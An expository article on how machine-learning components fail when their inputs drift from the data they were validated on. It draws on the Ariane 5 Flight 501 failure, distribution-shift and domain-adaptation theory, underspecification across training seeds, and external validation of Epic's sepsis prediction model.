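# Unstated input assumptions of machine-learning components: how they fail across interfaces and how they can be declared

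## Ariane 5 and the undeclared limits of reused software

Developers build a machine-learning component, such as a classifier that reads chest X-rays or the speech recogniser behind a telephone service, by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing rules. They measure how well it works on a sample of inputs, and the figure they publish holds for inputs like those in the sample. The people who later build the component into a larger system connect to it through an interface, which normally specifies the format of the input (an image of a given size, a string of text) but not what kind of images or texts the developers tested. This missing information is the component's unstated input assumption. When a different hospital or another AI model starts to supply the inputs, the component can fail even though nobody has altered it and the inputs still match the specified format.

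Engineers encountered this kind of failure before machine learning was common. In June 1996, the first European Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after ignition because its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, produced a number too large for the format reserved for it. The software had no learned components, so investigators could trace the failure step by step from the assumption that the number would fit to the explosion.

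### The chain of events

The rocket carried four Cluster satellites for studying how the Sun and the Earth interact, according to *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a notice the European Space Agency (ESA) published two days after the launch. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board finished in July, and its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), describes the sequence of events in detail.

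Ariane 5 measured its attitude with an inertial reference system (SRI, from its French name). The SRI had laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, which turned their signals into angles and velocities and sent these over a data bus to the on-board computer. The on-board computer steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The rocket had two SRIs with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

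The fault lay in the alignment function, which works out the directions of gravity and north before launch and assumes that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers kept it running for 50 seconds after the SRI entered flight mode so that they could restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, and the function ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

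During those seconds the function kept calculating horizontal bias (BH), an indicator of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the platform senses. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start than Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. BH in the standby unit exceeded that limit 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignition command, about 30 seconds into the flight. The conversion raised an exception, which signals that an operation has failed. The code did not guard this conversion, and the SRI's specification required the unit to respond to every exception by reporting the failure on the bus, storing the circumstances in memory, and stopping the processor.

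The standby unit therefore stopped, and about 0.05 seconds later so did the active unit, which was running the same program on the same motion. This left the on-board computer without a healthy unit. Part of the data it now received from the active unit was a diagnostic bit pattern, which it processed as flight data. It calculated a correction for a deviation that had not occurred and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage. The separation triggered self-destruction 39 seconds after the ignition command. The alignment function would have run for about eight more seconds. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million dollars, and a year's delay to the programme.

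### How the limit escaped notice

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. Their analysis of the code found seven variables at risk of causing this kind of exception, but they protected only four, because checks used computing time and they had set a workload ceiling of 80 per cent for the SRI computer. They reasoned that the other three, including BH, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together, but the source code contained no reference to its justification, and in the mass of project documents the assumption was, in the Board's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

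It is doubtful that anyone had established the reasoning even for Ariane 4. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) holds that the analysis was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory and became wrong only with Ariane 5. BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It concluded that the designers had not fully understood which values BH might take after lift-off. Furniss, in a report for FlightGlobal, counts 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with the unit. Those launches were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4, but they did not show where its limit lay.

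Finding the limit in time would have required the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the SRI's requirements and specification. The Board records this agreement without giving a reason, but other decisions suggest that the project left the trajectory out because it regarded the SRI as proven. The project was reluctant to change software that worked well on Ariane 4, and it counted the unit as already qualified when it planned the system tests.

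The omission carried over into testing. The SRI went through environmental tests harsher than the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it against the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but the Board explains that engineers can put the unit on a turntable that imitates the angular movements and feed it artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. If the supplier had run this test, or if it had been part of acceptance testing, the overflow would have appeared before launch.

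Simulations of complete flights were another chance to find the fault. The team first planned to include the real SRIs, with simulated signals in place of the sensors, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead. It argued that the SRIs were already qualified, that the test electronics could not supply precise enough signals, that only a model could imitate failure modes, and that the SRI's 1-millisecond cycle was poorly matched to the simulator's 6-millisecond cycle. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still judged the decision a risk, because a system test has to verify the whole system for its particular application, and earlier use on Ariane 4 was no substitute. After the crash, investigators ran the SRI software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

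Besides better tests, the Board wanted equipment's limits to be documented. The SRI's specification did not list the operational restrictions that resulted from its implementation. The Board held that such a declaration of limitation should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that it would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. It therefore recommended a qualification review of each item of equipment that contains software, with all restrictions on its use made explicit (R4), and the inclusion of trajectory data in specifications and test requirements (R10). ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also lists R5, under which the project is to identify all implicit assumptions in the code about the values that equipment provides and check them against the restrictions on that equipment.

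R4 and R10 depend on each other. Under R4, the supplier, who builds the component, should in effect state its range. Under R10, the integrator, who builds the component into a larger system and is responsible for the whole, should state the conditions it will meet there. Both statements are needed to check whether the component's range covers those conditions. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that information on normal and failure behaviour would go up from the equipment level, and that information on how the equipment would be used in flight would come down from the system level.

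Specialists disagreed about where to state the limit. Jézéquel and Meyer wanted it in the code. In their method, each routine begins with a precondition, a testable statement of what its caller must supply. Here, the precondition would require the horizontal bias not to exceed a named maximum. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, chiefly because a quality team would have checked every call against the precondition. They conceded that the run-time check would probably have been turned off in flight because the computer was so busy. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, did not place the fault in the code. The horizontal bias depends on the rocket's velocity, so its range follows from physics and the mission, and he saw no reason to expect a programmer to know it. The conversion met the specification its programmers had received, and a hardware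 version with equally little room for the value would also have failed. His point weakens the case for relying on preconditions alone, because the precondition would have held in every test that used only Ariane 4 velocities.

### Basic concepts

As with the SRI, someone has to compare the inputs a learned component can handle with those it will receive. The terms for this comparison come largely from statistics.

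An interface is the boundary where one component passes data to another, together with the agreed form of that data. Agreeing on the form does little to ensure that the components will work together. The Ariane team connected real SRIs to the on-board computer before the flight, but those tests covered electrical integration and bus communication, not the flight values.

A learned component is a part of a system that has learned its behaviour from data. Its developers choose a model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm sets them so that the model's outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. The developers then count the model's errors on separate examples, the test data. These are a sample from a population of pairs (x, y) with joint probability distribution p(x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct output. The measured error estimates the average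 error over that population. The validated distribution is the distribution of inputs x in the population.

The frequencies matter because the test result is an average. Suppose that 95 per cent of a vision model's test images show daylight and 5 per cent show night, and that the model makes errors on 2 per cent of the daylight images and 30 per cent of the night images. Its overall error rate is then 3.4 per cent, but a customer who drives only at night will see an error rate of 30 per cent.

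The operating envelope consists of the inputs and conditions for which someone has shown how the component performs. It can be narrower than the validated distribution, since three foggy images in a test set of thousands show next to nothing about fog. (Engineers in driving and aviation write the conditions under which a system is to function into an operational design domain.)

In use, inputs and correct outputs follow another distribution, q(x, y), and a difference between p and q is called a distribution shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the general problem of bounding the error under q in terms of the error under p and a measure of the shift. Without such a bound, a good test result guarantees nothing about the error under q.

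A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), where the bar means "given". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift from this by holding one factor fixed while its partner changes:

- Shift in inputs (covariate shift): q(x) differs from p(x), while y given x stays the same. A camera model trained on daytime images goes to work at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
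- Shift in class frequencies (label shift or prior probability shift): q(y) differs from p(y), while x given y stays the same. Prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who have it show the same signs as before, as in *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025).
- Shift in the input-output relation (concept shift): y given x changes, while the inputs stay the same. The same count of cars at a junction leads to different traffic minutes later, as in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025).

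Usage varies, most of all for label shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* defines it with y given x held fixed, unlike the more usual definition above. The difference matters for a test that detects 90 per cent of infections and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of healthy people. Half of all positive results are right if one person in ten has the infection, but only about 8 per cent are right if one in a hundred has it, even though the signs of the disease are the same. An integrator therefore needs the supplier to declare how common the infection is among the patients who may be tested, as well as which patients those are.

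A pure shift in the input-output relation is the hardest to notice because the inputs look the same as before. A runtime monitor, which runs beside a component and flags inputs outside its operating envelope, has nothing to flag. Such shifts can come from unrecorded factors. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* allows for hidden causes and labelling errors by treating the correct output y for a given input x as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed value. If a hidden cause is more common at one site than at another, the relation between x and y can differ between them.

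Reusing the software on Ariane 5 caused the equivalent of a shift in inputs. The correct value of BH for a given motion was the same as on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 moved in ways that Ariane 4 had not.

### Where a learned component differs from the Ariane software

The Ariane limit existed in the code. A reader who found the conversion could work out the largest permissible BH from the integer format and see that similar conversions nearby were protected. For some explicitly written software, tools can recover an unstated assumption. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) examines software that controls a satellite's orientation, modelled in the engineering language Simulink. A formal check shows that the software meets a requirement for some inputs and violates it for others, and the tool EPIcuRus then infers conditions on the inputs under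 which the requirement holds. The method requires a Simulink model and a formal requirement.

A learned component has no line of code that states which inputs it can handle correctly. Its parameters define an output for every input of the right format, and none of them marks the edge of the validated distribution. There is usually no formal requirement either. Whether a scan shows pneumonia, for example, is a fact about the patient that can't be derived from the parameters. Even someone who knew every parameter would need data from a new site to find out where the component's answers become wrong there.

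The Ariane software raised an exception when a value exceeded its limit, but a learned component usually returns a plausible answer in that situation. A typical image classifier, for example, converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, even when the image resembles nothing in the training data. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* gives the example of a model that is fitted to one part of a range and predicts wrongly in the rest. The paper's application is traffic signals, where the input is the number of vehicles in each lane. A number higher than any in the training data is still a valid number, so the controller will keep setting the lights.

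The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended (R3) that no sensor should ever stop sending its best-effort data. Learned components already work this way by default, but they don't mark which of their answers are guesses. Marking them would help only if the component that receives them could process the mark. For example, the SRI did report its failure, but the on-board computer still steered by the diagnostic pattern.

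Interfaces of this kind would multiply if advanced AI were built as many bounded services, each using narrower ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI can take this form, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. It counts separating a service's function from its implementation among the most fundamental principles of such systems. The SRI's restrictions, however, came from its implementation, and a client who knows only a service's function will not learn of such restrictions unless the supplier declares them.

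## How training data become an unwritten input specification

The supplier of a learned component usually gives the integrator a test score, such as 96 per cent accuracy. An integrator who relies on that score has in effect accepted the test data as an input specification, usually without having seen them.

### Test scores as averages

A test score estimates the expected risk, which is the average loss of a model f over the whole population of inputs x and correct outputs y:

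R_p(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows the distribution p

The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected risk is the error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average loss on the test examples is likely to be from the expected risk. With 10,000 independent test examples, the measured error rate has at least a 95 per cent chance of lying within 1.4 percentage points of the expected risk.

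*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such a test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract covers no other distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires the test examples to come from the population whose error rate is being estimated. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the usual guarantee therefore fails when a model moves from one domain to another.

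*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a study of learned components in aircraft, calculates a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model is wrong. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are as systematic as those of the Ariane software. Chance affects only which input comes next. If the inputs the model gets wrong become more common, its failure probability rises even though the model has not changed. Pai therefore counts a careful description of input frequencies among the key requirements for an operational design domain.

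The vision model discussed earlier is wrong on 2 per cent of daylight images and 30 per cent of night images. Its test images were 95 per cent daylight, and it was right on 96.6 per cent of them. At a site where daylight and night images are equally common, it is right on only 84 per cent (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.70) and makes almost five times as many errors. A model that was right on 96.6 per cent of both kinds would have the same test score and would keep it at the new site.

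Separate figures for each group would show the difference. *Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components* (Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers record a component's accuracy for each context of use. In its invented example, a fraud detector for online shops is right on 95 per cent of domestic purchases on weekdays but only 75 per cent of international purchases at weekends. The same record gives the detector's accuracy range as 88 to 95 per cent, which excludes the 75 per cent for its weakest context.

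### Estimating accuracy on new inputs

An integrator who has the accuracy for each group can repeat the calculation with the proportions at the new site. The general form of this method is reweighting. Each test example receives a weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), which compares how common its input is at the new site (q) with how common it is in the test population (p). The weighted average of the losses then estimates the expected risk at the new site:

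R_q(f) = E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows p

For the vision model, a night image counts 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 times, and a daylight image about 0.53 times.

Reweighting works only if the same input has the same correct output, or the same mix of correct outputs, in the test population and at the new site. Weighting whole groups also requires the inputs within each group to be distributed the same way in both. Every kind of input at the new site must also have some chance of occurring in the test population (that is, lie within its support), because where p(x) is zero, there is no test example to weight.

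The estimate becomes unreliable long before p(x) reaches zero. If the vision model's test set has 1,000 images, only 50 of them show night, and an accuracy of 70 per cent measured on 50 images has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. This hardly affects the original test score, which has a margin of about 1 point, because night images make up only 5 per cent of the test set. After reweighting, the overall margin is more than 6 points.

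Outside the conditions that the training data cover, it is hard to predict even whether a model's error will rise or fall. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models that simulate physical systems under 25 conditions, arranged in a five-by-five grid by the scale of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting state. The training data covered three cells on the diagonal. Away from those cells, the error rose sharply, stayed about the same or fell, depending on the equation and the direction of the change.

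Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error at a new site without assuming that the labelling rule is the same there. Their theorem concerns models that sort inputs into two classes. If f belongs to a set H of possible models, then

R_q(f) ≤ R_p(f) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

The first term, R_p(f), is the error rate in the old population, which the test score estimates.

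The second term, ½ d(p, q), measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways that matter to the models in H. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree with each other under p and how often they do under q. An integrator can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, because measuring disagreement between models doesn't require correct answers. The paper shows how to estimate a closely related measure by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the greater the divergence.

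The last term, λ, is the smallest total error any single model in H could achieve in the two places, or the minimum of R_p(h) + R_q(h) over all h in H. It is small if one model in H works well in both. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter moved to a new user, who gets different mail than the original users did but generally agrees with them on what is spam.

The term λ enters the proof through h*, the model that achieves the minimum. At the new site, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where f and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½ d(p, q) higher than in the old population. In the old population, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_p(f) + R_p(h*). Adding these limits gives the theorem, with λ = R_p(h*) + R_q(h*).

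One of those errors is R_q(h*), which nobody can calculate without correct labels from the new site. Suppose two companies receive the same mix of e-mail, a tenth of it newsletters, and only the second company's staff regard newsletters as spam. The input distributions are identical, so d(p, q) is zero. But a filter that is perfect at the first company will be wrong on a tenth of the mail at the second, and λ is 0.1. If both companies agreed about newsletters, λ would be zero, but the unlabelled mail would look the same. If the second company labels a sample of its mail, it can measure the filter's error directly and no longer needs the bound.

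Calculating λ is laborious even with labels because it requires searching all of H using data from both places. *Multi-Source to Multi-Target Decentralized Federated Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes this as impractical when sites cannot pool their data. Reducing the divergence can also increase λ. Some methods train a model to represent old and new inputs so similarly that a classifier cannot separate them. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that λ, the lowest achievable joint error, was much higher on such representations than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. The models had lost information they needed to classify the inputs.

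The theorem is also too loose to give a usable figure in most cases. Its full version adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from samples. This term grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different patterns its models can fit. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place, the term is 0.57 at 95 per cent confidence, so the bound on the error rate would be 57 per cent even if all the other terms were zero.

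Practical methods estimate accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled inputs and give up the strict guarantee. *ALSA* (2025) compared seven of them, including two of its own, on variants of the CIFAR collections of small photographs. On one variant, the methods' average errors ranged from 0.6 to 8.7 percentage points. A different method came closest to the true accuracy on each of the four variants, so an integrator would need labels to know which estimate to believe. *ODD* (2025), named after an estimation method and not operational design domains, evaluates newer bounds partly by counting how often they hold on real data.

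### Different models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same expected risk. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other distributions, because testing them on the training distribution won't reveal the difference.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 1.2 with one infectious day, so both versions fit the early case numbers equally well. At the peak of the epidemic, however, the first version predicts that about 30 per cent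 of the population will be infected at once, and the second about 1.5 per cent. The fitting procedure's starting values determine which version it returns.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

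They found a similar pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies of disease) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from that camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not easily explain the extra variation.

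Underspecification differs from the problem of data that mislead every model in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that ignored them would have scored worse on the test. In an underspecified process, some models with equally good scores would work at the new site, but the developers cannot identify them by score.

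Recent experiments have found the same effect in speech and language models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser built around a language model, six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. On further recordings from the same collection, the word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the best audiobook score did worst.

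A user would not have seen this from the usual error margins. On a third collection, the word error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six versions, while the confidence interval for a single version was 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the choice of seed. Ginjala and colleagues also repeated the main comparison with three versions of a model four times as large, and the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Larger and more varied training data reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it. The experiments cover one family of models, in English, and mostly a single pass through the training data.

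Yang and Park (2026) investigated the cause in a much smaller setting in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, again changing only the seed. They then taught each model a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect cities. The four cities in each training example for this task were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model answered 89 per cent of new examples of this kind correctly. On examples that mixed cities from the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent across models, and the models that failed had done as well on the familiar kind of example as those that succeeded.

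Yang and Park then trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Copying the good model's internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 27 and 28 per cent after they had learned the new task. Copying its outputs left them at about 7 per cent, even though their outputs had become more similar to the good model's. This is strong evidence, at least on a small scale, that models can agree on familiar inputs and still differ in ways that matter on other inputs. Copying internal representations gave a similar benefit in real language models, the 160- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia.

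Other work suggests that such differences have limits. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 new training runs of Pythia models with different seeds, in which training mostly progressed in a highly consistent way, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew closer together again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The models agreed least on rare words and on content words (as opposed to words such as "the" and "of"). A test average gives rare words little weight, so it detects this disagreement poorly.

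Evidence also suggests that models with better test scores tend to do better on shifted data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes this as a useful rule for choosing between models but notes that some benchmarks do not follow it. Its experiments changed how strongly the source of a text was associated with the correct label. Accuracy in the worst-served group before the change did not correlate strongly with the same measure afterwards, although this comparison included only five seeds. This result is compatible with the rule, because a model that scores 86 per cent may well be more robust than one that scores 76 per cent, while two models that both score 76 per cent can still differ in how they respond to a new camera or accent.

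Models with the same overall score can disagree even on familiar inputs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two versions of a language model that are each right 60 per cent of the time but give the same answer in only 20 per cent of cases, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy. Equally accurate models can also assign an input to the same class using different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. Such models will disagree when one of those features changes its meaning. A supplier who retrains a component and obtains the same score therefore cannot assume that it will behave as before at a customer's site.

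### Other assumptions about the input

The test data reached the model only after people had collected, selected, converted and labelled them. Their choices are part of the implicit specification too, and an input can have the right format and still violate them:

- Preprocessing: how the developers cropped and scaled images, filtered sound or split text, and in what order.
- Units: a blood glucose value of 99 in milligrams per decilitre is 5.5 in millimoles per litre, and a field that accepts any number will accept either.
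- Codes for missing values: a zero or −999 may mean that nobody took a measurement. A model trained with one code will treat another as a real value.
- Sampling and exclusion rules: if the developers removed blurred photographs before the test, the score applies only to sharp ones.
- Time period: when the developers collected the data, and over how many days or seconds each input summarises events.
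- Labelling instructions: who decided on the correct output and by what rule, including the treatment of borderline cases such as the newsletters.

Whether the integrator has to know all of this depends partly on where the component begins. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. His learned component includes the step that converts the camera's video into images, so that the network receives the same type of input in use as in training. If the supplier delivers only the network, the integrator has to reproduce that conversion.

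Pai's system also contains an assumption about time. It decides whether there is a sign from a series of 12 images, a number that depends partly on a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots. The camera has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, if the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the system has about 1.2 seconds to collect the images. At 35 knots it would have about 0.2 seconds. The images could look normal, and the limit would come from the speed of the vehicle, as it did on Ariane 5.

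### Assumptions lost at handover

Most of these facts are known to someone when a component is built. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied how this information gets lost between the data scientists who build a model, the software engineers who integrate it and the staff who operate it. They interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020 and asked for examples of mismatch, which they defined as a problem caused by a wrong assumption about part of the system. The interviews yielded 140 mismatches, which the researchers traced to 232 pieces of information that people had not passed on.

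Of those 232 pieces, 36 per cent concerned the trained model. Of these, 17 per cent were test cases and test data, another 17 per cent were specifications of the model and its programming interface, and 14 per cent were decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints. Some software engineers received test data but found them inadequate for testing the integrated system, because they included no faulty or out-of-distribution inputs. Such data can confirm that the engineers have connected the model correctly, but they don't show the limits of the inputs it can handle.

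A further 24 per cent of the gaps concerned data. For raw data, nearly half of the gaps were about how, when and where the data were collected, or about their distribution. Almost a third involved the lack of a data dictionary, which explains each field and what a missing value in it means. For training data, the main gap was how they were produced from the raw data. Data scientists, in turn, often lacked statistics on the data in actual use, which they needed to judge whether their training data were suitable.

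The study shows what kinds of information go missing, but not how often this happens in the industry. Its 20 interviewees were contacts of the researchers, mostly data scientists, and too few for precise percentages. The researchers also counted only problems that shared information would have prevented, so the interviews cannot show how many failures have other causes. In a follow-up survey with 31 responses, 15 of them from the original interviewees, participants rated almost every type of information as important. Information about how the raw data were collected was rated important or very important by 81 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a data dictionary. Lewis and colleagues considered the collection details at least as important as the dictionary, because these details help an integrator judge whether the data resemble those the system will receive in operation.

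## Clinical prediction models at new hospitals

Hospitals provide the best measurements of how learned components perform outside the distribution they were validated on. Many hospitals run the same commercial model, and their records later show which patients developed the condition it predicts. Researchers can therefore validate the model externally, which means testing the finished model on data from a place or period its developers did not use. They have done this repeatedly for a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs.

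### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Validation studies measure two abilities. The first is discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also called AUROC or c-statistic). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

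The other ability is calibration: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 should have the condition.

A model can keep its discrimination at a new hospital but lose its calibration. Suppose that it gives 200 of 1,000 patients at hospital A a risk of 40 per cent, and 80 of these have the condition. It gives the other 800 a risk of 2.5 per cent, and 20 of these have it. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.83. Hospital B has the same number of patients without the condition (900), with the same scores, but only half as many with it: 40 in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. The AUC is still 0.83, but the true risks are now 25 per cent (40 of 160) and 1.3 per cent (10 of 790), so the model overstates both. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30 per cent would treat the whole high-risk group at B, even though its true risk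 is below that threshold.

Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients would die, and 4.1 per cent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

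### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score for each patient from the health record every 15 minutes. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but only 33 per cent of those with sepsis. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Of the flagged patients with sepsis, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or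 about one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so they did not count the same cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Later studies confirmed the low figure and found large differences between sites. The review of Epic's tools pooled three studies of the sepsis model, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and obtained an AUC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7 per cent of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance. With so many patients, even small differences would produce a high percentage, but these were large. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports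 published AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that each hospital can train on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised version in live use at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had first tuned it on local data. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's alert threshold to the score that caught 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

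| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The revision is a clear improvement, and its AUCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But its thresholds do not transfer between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

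The excluded cases result from a limit that Epic had declared. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If these patients count as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan is about 42 per cent instead of 60. Epic can state this limit, but how many patients it affects depends on how quickly each hospital draws and analyses blood.

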